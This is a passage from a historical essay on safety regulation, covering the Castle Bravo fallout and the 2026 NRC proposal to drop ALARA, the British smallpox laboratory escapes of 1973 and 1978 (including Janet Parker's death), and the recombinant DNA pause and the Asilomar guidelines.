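The injections reversed the custom of doctors experimenting on themselves, because the project moved a risk from its own staff to people who could not refuse it. For 46 years, secrecy prevented any public reaction to the lack of consent.

### Castle Bravo

Fallout was harder to keep secret. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. The designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million.

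The designers had misjudged how the lithium in the bomb would behave. About 40 per cent of it was the isotope lithium-6, which produces tritium, a fusion fuel, when neutrons hit it. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they expected to do almost nothing. In the explosion, very fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, producing more tritium and more neutrons, so the bomb had much more fuel than planned.

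The philosopher Toby Ord has compared this error with the ignition calculation, since in both cases the physicists had to know every reaction that mattered. The comparison is a fair warning about trusting experts' arithmetic, but the two calculations had different aims. The bomb designers were making a best estimate, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues assumed a reaction rate higher than they believed possible.

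Alvin Graves, who had stood behind Slotin in 1946, was by then scientific director of the test series. The test went ahead although the winds had begun to shift towards inhabited islands. Within hours, white ash made of coral and bomb debris was falling on Rongelap, about 160 kilometres away, and children played in it. The 64 people on the island received an estimated 1.75 grays before the US Navy evacuated them two days later. Many vomited, lost hair and suffered skin burns. The ash also reached 18 more Rongelap people on a neighbouring atoll, more than 150 people on Utrik, and 28 American servicemen at a weather station.

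The islanders went home to Rongelap in 1957, on American advice, and left again in 1985 because they feared the contamination. Most of those who had been under ten at the time of the test developed thyroid growths. American doctors had started to study the islanders within days of the test, so an accident in weapons research had made them subjects of medical research. Many islanders came to believe that the exposure was deliberate, but ACHRE found no evidence for this.

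A Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, was about 130 kilometres from the explosion and outside the danger zone the United States had announced. Ash covered the deck, and all 23 men on board fell ill. The boat reached its home port on 14 March, and Japanese newspapers broke the story two days later. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, falsely told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis from his blood transfusions.

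Officials found radioactive tuna in Japanese markets, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. The United States paid $2 million in compensation without accepting legal liability. The Bravo test had injured far more Marshall Islanders than fishermen, but the islanders lived in a territory that the United States controlled, while the fishermen came home to a country with a free press.

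### The geneticists' warning

Strauss and his commission maintained that fallout from the tests was too weak to harm the general public. Geneticists disagreed. Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments suggested that the number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose, with no safe dose. Most mutations with a visible effect are harmful. On this view, even a very small dose would injure some of the descendants of those exposed if enough people received it.

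In June 1956 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, which included Muller, published this argument. The panel advised that people should receive on average no more than 10 roentgens from artificial sources before the age of 30, by which age most would have had about half their children. It estimated that over those 30 years Americans received about 4.3 roentgens from natural radiation and about 3 from medical X-rays, and that fallout would add about 0.1 if weapons testing continued at the same rate.

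By the panel's numbers, doctors were giving the population about 30 times as much radiation as the bomb tests were, yet the public was much angrier about the tests. A patient usually agrees to an X-ray and hopes to benefit from it, while nobody had asked families in Tokyo or St Louis about strontium in their milk. People may also have misjudged the sizes of the two risks.

Opponents of today's rules often trace them to this episode. *Department of Energy ends ALARA* attributes the belief that any dose causes cancer to Muller's fly experiments, interpreted amid Cold War fear. This is partly right, because the geneticists were extrapolating from insects and high doses. Studies of children born to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have not found a clear increase in inherited disease. But the evidence on cancer came later, much of it from the survivors themselves, and does not depend on the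 fly experiments.

### Limits for people who are not workers

The international radiation committee first advised a separate limit for large populations in 1954, at a tenth of the limit for workers. It was already working on the change in 1953, so Bravo probably did not cause it. The fallout dispute and the geneticists' report had more influence on the stricter limits that followed. In 1960 US federal guidance allowed a member of the public up to 5 millisieverts a year above natural and medical exposure. It also limited the average across the whole population to 1.7 millisieverts a year, or about 50 over 30 years. This second limit was for genetic reasons, because the effect on future generations depends on the total number of mutations, regardless of who carries them.

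The US now limits radiation exposure to 1 millisievert a year for the public and 50 for workers. The public limit is lower partly because the public includes children and pregnant women, who are more vulnerable. Workers are also trained, wear dosimeters and are exposed for only part of their lives, while people living near a plant may be exposed from birth without knowing it. Workers are paid and can, at least in theory, resign. Dose limits for the public therefore protect people who have not consented to the risk, and they came half a century after the first advice to X-ray operators.

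Protests against the tests grew in the late 1950s. In St Louis, scientists collected children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a fission product that behaves like calcium and settles in bone. The chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against testing from about 11,000 scientists. Teller and a colleague, Albert Latter, answered that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. They may have been roughly right about the size of the risk to one person, but people could not choose whether to be exposed to fallout, as they can choose what they eat.

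In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Recommending it on television, President Kennedy said that the children who might get cancer from fallout were "not a statistical issue". Both sides also wanted the treaty because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the previous autumn and because they hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and many followed. France and China refused to sign, and China exploded a bomb in the atmosphere as late as 1980.

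### The linear no-threshold model

In place of the old tolerance dose, regulators adopted the linear no-threshold model, which applies the geneticists' reasoning to cancer:

*extra lifetime risk = a constant × dose*

A common value of the constant for fatal cancer is about 5 per cent per sievert. At that value, a dose of 20 millisieverts would add a risk of 0.1 per cent, a dose of 1 millisievert would add a risk of 1 in 20,000, and even the smallest dose would add some risk.

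The model explains how Teller and Pauling could view the same fallout so differently. If everyone alive in 1956 had received the 0.1 roentgen (about 1 millisievert) that the geneticists estimated for Americans, each person's risk of dying from it would have been only 1 in 20,000, but among 2.8 billion people that amounts to 140,000 deaths.

Nobody can check such a prediction by counting deaths. Suppose a million people each receive 1 millisievert, and the model predicts 50 extra deaths. About a fifth of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, which would be 200,000 of the million. Chance alone would move that total up or down by about 400, so an increase of 50 would be undetectable.

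The linear model is therefore partly a policy for dealing with uncertainty. Among the Japanese bomb survivors, cancer risk rises roughly in proportion to dose down to about 100 millisieverts, but below that the data are too noisy to show whether the pattern continues. Some researchers think that cells completely repair the damage from small doses, which would mean that doses below some threshold are harmless. Others think that small doses are good for people, an idea called hormesis. Two very large studies of radiation workers now point towards the linear model. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), both have so far found that some cancers increase in line with total dose even at low doses.

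If no dose is completely safe, a dose just under the legal limit still carries some risk, and it makes sense to reduce the dose further when this is cheap. The international commission advised in 1959 that doses should be "as low as practicable". The wording later became "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, and US regulators adopted the principle in the 1970s. A hospital or power station has to meet the limit and then take further steps to get below it if they are reasonable given their cost. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* describes ALARA as a balancing test, with the linear model supplying only one side.

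### The 2026 proposal to drop ALARA

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and most other uses of radioactive material in the United States. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. In the order, he said that both lacked a sound scientific basis. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, dropped ALARA the same year without a public rulemaking.

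The NRC announced its own proposal on 1 July 2026. It kept the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support to use in a regulation. It also declined to adopt a threshold, citing a 2020 analysis which suggested that any threshold for cancer could be no higher than 10 millisieverts, well below the annual limit for workers. But it proposed to remove ALARA from its rules.

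| | Present rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Doses below the limits | Keep them as low as reasonably achievable | Take specified steps at specified doses, such as training above 1 millisievert a year and individual monitoring above 5 |
| Limit for workers | 50 millisieverts a year; more only by special arrangement | 50, but up to 100 in one year if the five-year average stays below 50 |
| Limit for the public | 1 millisievert a year | 1, with higher limits possible case by case |
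| Constraint on radioactive releases | 0.1 millisievert a year to a nearby resident | 0.25 |

The NRC argues that inspectors and companies have come to treat "reasonably achievable" as "possible", and have kept cutting tiny doses "without a reasonable stopping point". In 2021 it rejected petitions to abolish ALARA because the rule required only reasonable measures. It still interprets the rule that way, but no longer believes that a clarification would change how people apply it. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, writes in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* that engineers designing new reactors need to know in advance what the regulator will accept.

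Some specialists in radiation protection agree that ALARA has gone wrong in practice. McDermott (2026), in *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*, gives an example from Kathryn Higley, the president of the council that advises the government on radiation. A worker entering an area with slightly radioactive air may have to wear a respirator and full protective clothing, work more slowly and risk heat stress. These precautions could do more harm than the radiation. Higley likes some parts of the proposal and objects to others. She points out that workers' average doses have stayed far below 50 millisieverts a year under ALARA, and that without it the United States may need to adopt the internationally recommended average of 20.

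The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, opposes the change. In the group's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), Edwin Lyman accuses the NRC of accepting that risk rises with every dose but letting people receive more to save companies money. He told McDermott that ALARA already allows trade-offs with cost, and that the NRC should improve it. Some people who live near nuclear sites think even the existing limits are too weak. Rebecca Chin, who co-chairs a town nuclear committee in Massachusetts, wrote that the limits fail to protect the most vulnerable (*Longtime radiation safety rule 'ALARA' on the chopping block*, 2026).

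A regulator can consistently keep the linear model and drop ALARA, because the model estimates the risk and somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. But if every millisievert carries the same risk, avoiding one is worth the same at a dose of 40 millisieverts as at 10, and a regulator could set a price for it. Zhang reports that the NRC offers $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost, so a measure that spares ten workers 1 millisievert each would be worth up to $5,200. A duty to take every measure below that price would have kept the purpose of ALARA and removed most of the vagueness. The proposal instead lets companies use such calculations to justify doing less, and otherwise relies mainly on the dose limits.

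The NRC estimates that the higher constraint on releases would raise the risk of fatal cancer from 0.04 to 0.09 per 100 people exposed at that level for 70 years. Both figures come from the linear model. For the higher one, 0.25 millisieverts a year for 70 years is 17.5 millisieverts, which at 5 per cent per sievert gives a risk of 0.09 per cent. The estimates are for a hypothetical person living at the plant's fence, and the NRC expects real doses to be much lower.

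The expected savings are also small: the NRC estimates about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist who accepts much of the proposal, told Nuclear News that the savings could disappear if workers asked for higher pay. He also thinks that very low releases have made it easy to answer claims that power stations harm their neighbours, and that higher releases would make those claims harder to answer.

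Nicole Martinez, another health physicist, supports the graded steps but worries about consent. She says employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses, and workers might know less about their exposure if individual monitoring starts at 5 millisieverts. She would start it at 1. She also doubts that a regulator can sensibly extend the yearly limit without counting a worker's lifetime dose. The proposal is easier to defend for people who care for relatives treated with radioactive drugs. The NRC (2026) would let these caregivers choose to receive a higher dose, which is close to what Mill would have recommended.

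More than 550 people joined a public meeting on the proposal in August, according to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Several asked for more time to comment, but the NRC refused because a delay would have made it harder to carry out the president's order on schedule. Comments closed on 31 August. On 22 October, the NRC completed a rule on test data from government reactors, which it called the first major change to its reactor rules under the order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). By then, it had not announced a final decision on ALARA.

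## Smallpox escapes from British laboratories, 1973 and 1978

Someone who catches a disease at work can take it home and pass it on, whereas radiation from an accident at a workbench gets weaker with distance. Microbiologists nevertheless treated infection as an ordinary hazard of their job for most of the twentieth century. Until 1975, no outside body in Britain advised on which laboratories should handle the most dangerous human diseases.

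### Counting laboratory infections

In 1950 the American microbiologists Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike asked 5,000 US laboratories about unreported infections among their staff. Slightly more than half replied. Sulkin and Pike combined the answers with published cases from several countries and kept adding new ones. By 1978 their list contained 4,079 infections and 168 deaths. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) lists the most common diseases as brucellosis, Q fever, typhoid, hepatitis and tuberculosis. It also notes that the United States still had no national body that tracked such infections or regulated laboratories operating within a single state.

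The true numbers were certainly higher, because people who feared blame had a reason to keep quiet. Infections seem to have rarely spread to outsiders. Published reports from 1979 to 2015 describe about 2,380 people who fell ill from laboratory work. Those people infected 19 outsiders, such as relatives and nurses, or fewer than one for every hundred cases. But the laboratory cases include bystanders infected near the laboratory, so the figure of 19 understates the harm to third parties.

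The average is also a poor guide to smallpox, because smallpox spreads easily from person to person and brucellosis rarely does. Smallpox specialists had a different reason for confidence. *Laboratory diagnosis of smallpox*, a history of Britain's reference laboratory at Colindale in London, records that the laboratory examined 2,696 specimens from suspected cases up to 1970 without a demonstrated infection among its staff. But smallpox laboratories regularly vaccinated their staff, so the vaccine could have kept them healthy even if the virus was escaping from the laboratory.

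### The London outbreak of 1973

In March 1973 a young assistant at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine caught smallpox. She had been present while a colleague harvested the virus from infected hens' eggs on an open bench. Her doctors did not recognise the disease at first and put her on an ordinary hospital ward. Two people visiting the patient in the next bed caught it and died. A nurse also fell ill but recovered.

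*Smallpox in Non-Endemic Countries*, a chapter in the World Health Organization's official history of smallpox eradication, lists three known laboratory outbreaks and one suspected one, all in Britain after the disease had stopped circulating there. In a country where smallpox was common, nobody could have told an escape from an ordinary case unless the patient worked in a laboratory, so this does not mean that British laboratories were unusually careless.

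The government appointed a committee of inquiry under a lawyer, P. J. Cox. It found that the assistant had been exposed to virus on the open bench, without a safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker. The committee drew up an interim code for smallpox laboratories, which the chief medical officer circulated in June 1973. In it, the committee advised laboratories to offer vaccination to everyone in departments in the same building. The committee also wanted a permanent group of experts to list dangerous organisms and write rules for handling them.

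A working party under Sir George Godber, a senior government doctor, then tried to find out who held such organisms, because nobody had a complete list. It identified 39 organisms that it said no laboratory should keep without authorisation, and called them Category A. Five of them, including the viruses that cause smallpox, rabies and Lassa fever, mainly threatened people. The rest threatened only animals. Of the establishments that answered its questionnaire, 115 held a Category A organism and 19 held smallpox virus.

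The government set up the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group on the working party's advice, and the group first met in November 1975. A laboratory that wanted to handle a Category A organism would apply to a government department, and the group's 18 members would advise on whether the laboratory was suitable. The working party thought the scheme could only be voluntary at first, but it expected legal powers to follow because the public had "a right to expect powers of enforcement to exist".

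Within three years, two deaths among hospital visitors had led to a national but voluntary system of outside review. Laboratories already had some legal duties under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which required employers to avoid endangering their staff and the public. Inspectors could enforce the Act.

### Janet Parker

Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer, worked in the anatomy department of the University of Birmingham's medical school, one floor above a smallpox laboratory. She fell ill on 11 August 1978. A doctor mistook her rash for a reaction to an antibiotic, and she did not reach hospital until 24 August. That evening Henry Bedson, the professor who ran the smallpox laboratory, examined fluid from her blisters under an electron microscope and saw the brick-shaped particles of a pox virus. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother also caught smallpox but recovered,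 and health officials quarantined more than 300 people.

The last known natural case in the world had been in Somalia the previous October, and the World Health Organization (WHO) was about to certify that smallpox was gone. The government asked the microbiologist Reginald Shooter to investigate. His team finished in under four months, and the government published its findings as the *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (Shooter, 1980). Four of the six members also belonged to the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, so they were partly reviewing their own decisions, but they still judged them severely.

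The virus almost certainly came from the laboratory. Specialists in London could not distinguish Parker's virus from Abid, a strain taken from a three-year-old boy in Pakistan in 1970. Bedson's staff had received the strain in May and were working with it in late July, when Parker was probably infected.

### The laboratory downstairs

Bedson's staff were supposed to handle live smallpox virus only in a safety cabinet in an inner room about eight feet square. A larger outer room held the freezer, the incubators and a low-speed centrifuge. The laboratory closed as soon as Bedson made the diagnosis, so Shooter and his colleagues never saw it in operation and relied on what the staff told them, the laboratory's records and tests of the equipment.

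The staff described several departures from their own rules. They sucked fluid from culture dishes, sometimes 90 in a session, on the open bench because the cabinet was too small. During experiments they walked into the outer room to use the centrifuge or the freezer, still wearing the gowns and gloves in which they had handled the virus. They did not routinely disinfect the outsides of containers before moving them. They sterilised their gowns once a week, although the rules required it after each use.

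The work had also grown. Bedson was studying how to tell smallpox from similar viruses found in animals, and a new method needed much more virus. In May 1978 he obtained 22 more strains, and the pace of work rose, perhaps tenfold. WHO wanted fewer laboratories to hold the virus, to reduce the risk of an escape, and Bedson had agreed to stop all smallpox research by the end of the year. That deadline gave his staff a reason to hurry.

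Bedson had little time to watch them because he had taken charge of the whole department in 1975. A researcher who started smallpox work that year said he had never supervised her while she handled the live virus. A trainee who had come straight from school was allowed to work with smallpox after nine months.

He was much more careful about vaccination. He vaccinated the laboratory's staff every year and the rest of his department every two years, and offered it to their families. The university had decided in 1973 to offer vaccination throughout the medical school, but let the policy lapse. Anatomy staff could not remember anyone offering it to them, and Parker had last been vaccinated in 1966.

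The people who handled the virus were therefore among the best protected in the building. Unlike the X-ray operators, who could see their own burns, a vaccinated virologist could spread smallpox virus around a room and feel well. Bedson's staff thus had much less warning from their own health that they were endangering the people upstairs.

### The photographer of 1966

One of Parker's predecessors in the studio had also caught smallpox, in February 1966. He had variola minor, a milder form of the disease, and was probably the first case in an outbreak that infected 73 people in the West Midlands, none of whom died. Bedson's records show that the laboratory was growing variola minor on 7 February and harvested it three days later, within the period when the photographer probably caught it.

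The university held no formal inquiry. Smallpox was still common abroad, and people tended to blame travellers or recent immigrants. The head of the virology department invited two outside experts to check the laboratory's safety, and both were satisfied. Shooter thought the photographer had probably caught the disease from the laboratory, but that this was impossible to prove after twelve years.

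If that is right, far more outsiders caught smallpox from research in 1966 than in 1973 and 1978 together, but the 1966 outbreak led to no new rules. One reason may be that the disease was mild. Another is that hardly anyone connected the outbreak with research, whereas in 1973 the source was obvious because the first patient worked at the school.

### The 1976 inspection

The advisory group's inspector spent half a day at Bedson's laboratory on 4 February 1976. Nobody was working in the smallpox room during the visit, although the laboratory's day book recorded considerable work that day. The inspector tested the airflow in the safety cabinet, talked to Bedson and accepted his assurances. He did not check the laboratory item by item against the working party's code.

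He knew that it lacked an airlock, a shower, changing facilities and a steriliser with doors on both sides of the wall, all of which the code called for. He recommended approval anyway, because Bedson was experienced and safety-conscious, Bedson supervised the few named people who did the work, and the region needed a laboratory to diagnose suspected cases. The advisory group agreed. It could relax the code, and its experts believed that people had long worked safely with smallpox in worse conditions.

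The inspector did not ask whether the work required staff to leave the smallpox room with cultures. He missed a loose panel covering a service duct, and nobody mentioned the 1966 outbreak. The health department approved the laboratory in September 1976 and asked Bedson to seek new clearance if the staff, facilities or work changed significantly. Shooter found that all three had changed considerably by 1978, but Bedson had not sought it and nobody had gone back to check.

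Bedson was a member of the advisory group and had helped write the rules for pox viruses. When the university inspected its microbiology laboratories in 1975, he was on the team that inspected his own department. From 1977 he also chaired the university committee that oversaw dangerous organisms, which last met in February of that year. The university and the advisory group had good reason to ask for his advice, since few people knew more about smallpox, but they also relied on him to report problems in his own laboratory.

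### What WHO knew

WHO had more recent information than the advisory group. It published safety standards for smallpox laboratories in 1977, and Bedson wrote to WHO in March 1978 that his facilities "in no way match" them. He thought rebuilding a laboratory due to close in nine months would be unjustified. WHO replied that the expected benefit of his work "far exceeds the minimal risk".

Its inspectors visited on 4 May and reported "considerable reservations". They saw someone pipetting by mouth, which Bedson called a "temporary aberration" involving an ordinary pox virus. They did not comment on the ducts or the most dangerous practices that Shooter later described. WHO asked Bedson for his own assessment. On 2 June, a week after the 22 new strains arrived, he replied that the risks "must be minimal", partly because the scale of his work had declined.

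One of the inspectors agreed that the risks were probably minimal, but still thought the laboratory should meet the standard or give up smallpox "at the earliest possible date". WHO passed this on in a letter dated 1 August. Bedson read it on 24 August, when he came back from holiday, and answered that he could not upgrade the laboratory. He diagnosed smallpox in Parker that night.

Neither WHO nor Bedson had told the health department or the university about the inspectors' concerns. WHO was paying for some of the research and needed the results for its eradication campaign, so it had its own reasons to let the work continue. Parker and her colleagues also bore the risk, but nobody had asked them whether the benefit was worth it.

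### The duct and the court case

Parker had apparently never entered the laboratory. Shooter and his colleagues thought the virus had most probably reached her through a service duct that ran from the outer laboratory to a room directly above. She went to that room several times a day to telephone suppliers, and sat close to an ill-fitting panel on the duct. When the investigators released tracer particles in the laboratory, some reached the room. The duct could also explain why Parker was the only person infected at the medical school, since few other people used that telephone.

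This evidence shows that particles could travel this route, but not that enough live virus did to cause an infection. The investigators knew of no proven case of smallpox spreading through the air from laboratory cultures. They also thought a member of Bedson's department might have carried the virus to Parker's studio on hands or clothes.

They drew attention to 25 July, when Parker placed an unusually large number of orders and the laboratory was handling Abid. That date fits rather badly, because she fell ill 17 days later, at the very end of the incubation period given by the investigators, who put the usual interval at 10 to 12 days. The staff also handled Abid on 28 July and 1 August, 14 and 10 days before she fell ill. She used the telephone throughout this period, so the virus could still have reached her through the duct on a later date, but the large orders are weak evidence that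 it did.

Bedson killed himself in the first week of September, while Parker was still alive. Shooter wrote that Bedson had been "acutely concerned" about her illness and the reaction of the press and public. The investigators could not interview Bedson or Parker.

The Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, prosecuted the university under the 1974 Act. At the 1979 hearing, the defence disputed the duct theory, and the magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. The university said the dismissal showed that it was in no way at fault and that much of Shooter's assessment was wrong. In his foreword to the published findings, the health secretary, Patrick Jenkin, accepted that the route remained unexplained but thought the recommendations were still valuable.

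Jenkin was right to separate the two questions. Parker's virus matched the laboratory's strain regardless of the court's decision, and a laboratory can improve its practices without knowing which one caused an escape. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on punishment or damages after an accident. In Parker's case, specialists could identify the strain and only one nearby laboratory held it, but nobody could establish how the virus had reached her.

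### Compulsory controls

On 21 November 1978, a health minister told Parliament that "everything possible" was being done to ensure satisfactory precautions at laboratories handling dangerous organisms (Hansard 1978). A month later, Shooter recommended an immediate inspection of every other Category A laboratory. He also wanted annual reviews, a law requiring laboratories to notify the authorities before holding dangerous organisms, and inspectors who used a checklist, examined records and interviewed the people doing the work.

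Regulations in 1981 made it compulsory to notify the Health and Safety Executive, and a new Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens replaced the old group. The working party had proposed legal powers before Parker's death, but the accident made further delay much harder to defend.

The voluntary system failed to prevent a second escape, but only partly because it was voluntary. Bedson applied for approval and got it after a half-day visit, and a compulsory licence based on the same visit would probably have been granted too. A legal requirement would have mattered more later, when the work changed and he did not seek fresh clearance, but only if someone had checked. Shooter thought that following the existing safety rules would have prevented the escape, but he concluded that laboratories should not rely on good behaviour instead of physical barriers, because an airlock and a shower would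 have made it harder for bad habits to develop.

He also saw a limit to how strict the rules could be. A hospital laboratory may receive a Category A organism in a sample before anyone knows what is wrong with the patient. Most patients who might have such an infection have something else, and someone with severe malaria could die while waiting for a specialised laboratory to examine their blood. He accepted that some ordinary laboratories would have to examine these samples first.

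### Two official stocks

The other way to prevent escapes was to keep the virus in fewer places. WHO had adopted this policy before Parker fell ill, and planned to leave smallpox in five centres: London, Atlanta, Moscow, Tokyo and Bilthoven in the Netherlands. In July 1978 three British laboratories still held the virus. After the outbreak only St Mary's Hospital Medical School in London did, and Shooter thought even that laboratory should move out of a crowded city. By 1984 Britain had given up its stocks, and only the United States and the Soviet Union still held official ones.

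Scientists had wanted to keep the virus partly to find out whether smallpox survived in animals, the question behind Bedson's research. Some of their evidence came from smallpox-like viruses found in monkey cells in the Netherlands. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, another chapter of WHO's official history, concludes that no animal reservoir exists. The Dutch samples had probably been contaminated with smallpox in the laboratory. One of them was among the strains that Bedson's staff were handling when Parker caught the disease.

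The same chapter warned that any laboratory that had ever worked with smallpox might still have forgotten specimens in its freezers. In 2014 a researcher found several vials that were decades old at a US government site. Reviewers later found that neither agency involved had made one person fully responsible for the room and its contents, according to The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*.

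## Recombinant DNA: rules before any known harm

Molecular biologists put off some of their own experiments before anyone knew of any injury, in the same decade that Britain tightened its smallpox rules after people outside the laboratories had died. The biologists had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. An enzyme cuts the pieces so that their ends stick to each other. Scientists then put the joined DNA into a bacterium, often on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can carry and copy. The bacterium copies the foreign piece each time it divides, so one cell soon becomes billions that carry it.

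The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which geneticists had studied for decades. Strains of it also live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a modified strain escaped and thrived, nobody could recall it, and it could keep reproducing and passing on its new genes.

### The tumour-virus experiment

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters, but several million people had received early polio vaccine contaminated with the virus, apparently without a rise in their cancer rate.

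Mertz described the plan that June at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object to putting such genes into a bacterium that lives in people. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) quotes Pollack later calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". According to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), Berg at first saw no real danger and thought the work might help to explain cancer. After consulting other scientists, he postponed putting the virus genes into bacteria.

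Mertz also had doubts about genetic engineering in general and changed her project. In 1972 she and a colleague found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves sticky ends on any DNA it cuts, which made recombinant DNA much easier to produce. She used it to join SV40 to a plasmid, then sterilised the product without putting it into a living cell.

In January 1973, Berg helped organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Francis Black of Yale University argued that if five or ten people died, this "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, answered that the dead could easily be people "in no sense connected with the experimental work". After the conference, Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had been exposed, though none had fallen ill.

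### The Berg letter

By then Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and the hybrid worked in *E. coli*. When Boyer described the result at a meeting in June 1973, scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. Meanwhile, researchers were asking for plasmids, and some planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

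Berg and ten others published their response, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The group also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

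The pause had no legal force and some scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it. It was also short and fairly narrow, and its supporters had promised a meeting within months to decide what came next. Influenza researchers announced their own pause in 2012, and people who want AI developers to slow down often cite the 1974 letter.

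### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, about 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Nearly all were molecular biologists or scientists in related fields. A few lawyers also attended, as did 16 journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Berg chose the final list of participants.

The organisers limited the discussion to safety. GMWatch (2025), a campaign site critical of genetic modification, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's observation that they excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research. In the year of the meeting, Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, complained that it had given no explicit thought to the wider social and ethical consequences. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation before work resumed.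 Participants received copies but did not formally discuss it.

Even on safety, the guest list had gaps. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked the members of one panel how many had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had too little experience. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Nobody had invited organisations concerned with public health or workers' safety, although technicians would be the first people exposed.

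On the last evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on having a say. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, said an injured person might sue for negligence, or under strict liability, which can apply even to someone who took proper care. He added that the secretary of labor might get final authority over the scientists' experiments. Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, thinks this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish the job themselves.

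The organising committee stayed up that night to write a statement. Many participants objected to its details the next morning, but only four or five voted against it, including Watson, who now wanted to end the pause without the strict categories under discussion. Cohen voted no because he had not seen the final wording. Lunch was approaching, which may also have encouraged people to agree, so it is hard to know how much the lawyers influenced the vote.

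The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) allowed most work to resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. It deferred some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The precautions would be strict at first and change as knowledge improved.

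### How the guidelines worked

NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting and published full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were a condition of funding, so they did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. These roughly matched the four levels of risk in the Asilomar statement.

| Level | Main precautions | Work at a similar level in the Asilomar statement |
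|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary laboratory with open benches; daily disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| P2 | No pipetting by mouth; restricted entry during experiments | DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals |
| P3 | Separate from public areas; air flows inwards; open vessels only in safety cabinets | Random pieces of mammal DNA, in weakened bacteria |
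| P4 | Isolated building or area with airlocks; staff shower on leaving; treated air and waste | Organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage |

The scale drew on levels that US health agencies already used for dangerous microbes and tumour viruses. In the 1980s it became the system of biosafety levels 1 to 4 that laboratories now use for all kinds of infectious organisms. Henry Bedson's smallpox laboratory in Birmingham would not have qualified for P4 because it had no airlock or shower.

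The guidelines combined these barriers with biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. The mildest version relied on K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s and survived poorly in the gut. For riskier experiments, scientists had to use strains they had weakened further. These strains had to pass a test that *Appendix I* of a 2002 edition of the guidelines still includes. Under specified conditions, fewer than one cell in 100 million should survive or pass the new DNA to another organism.

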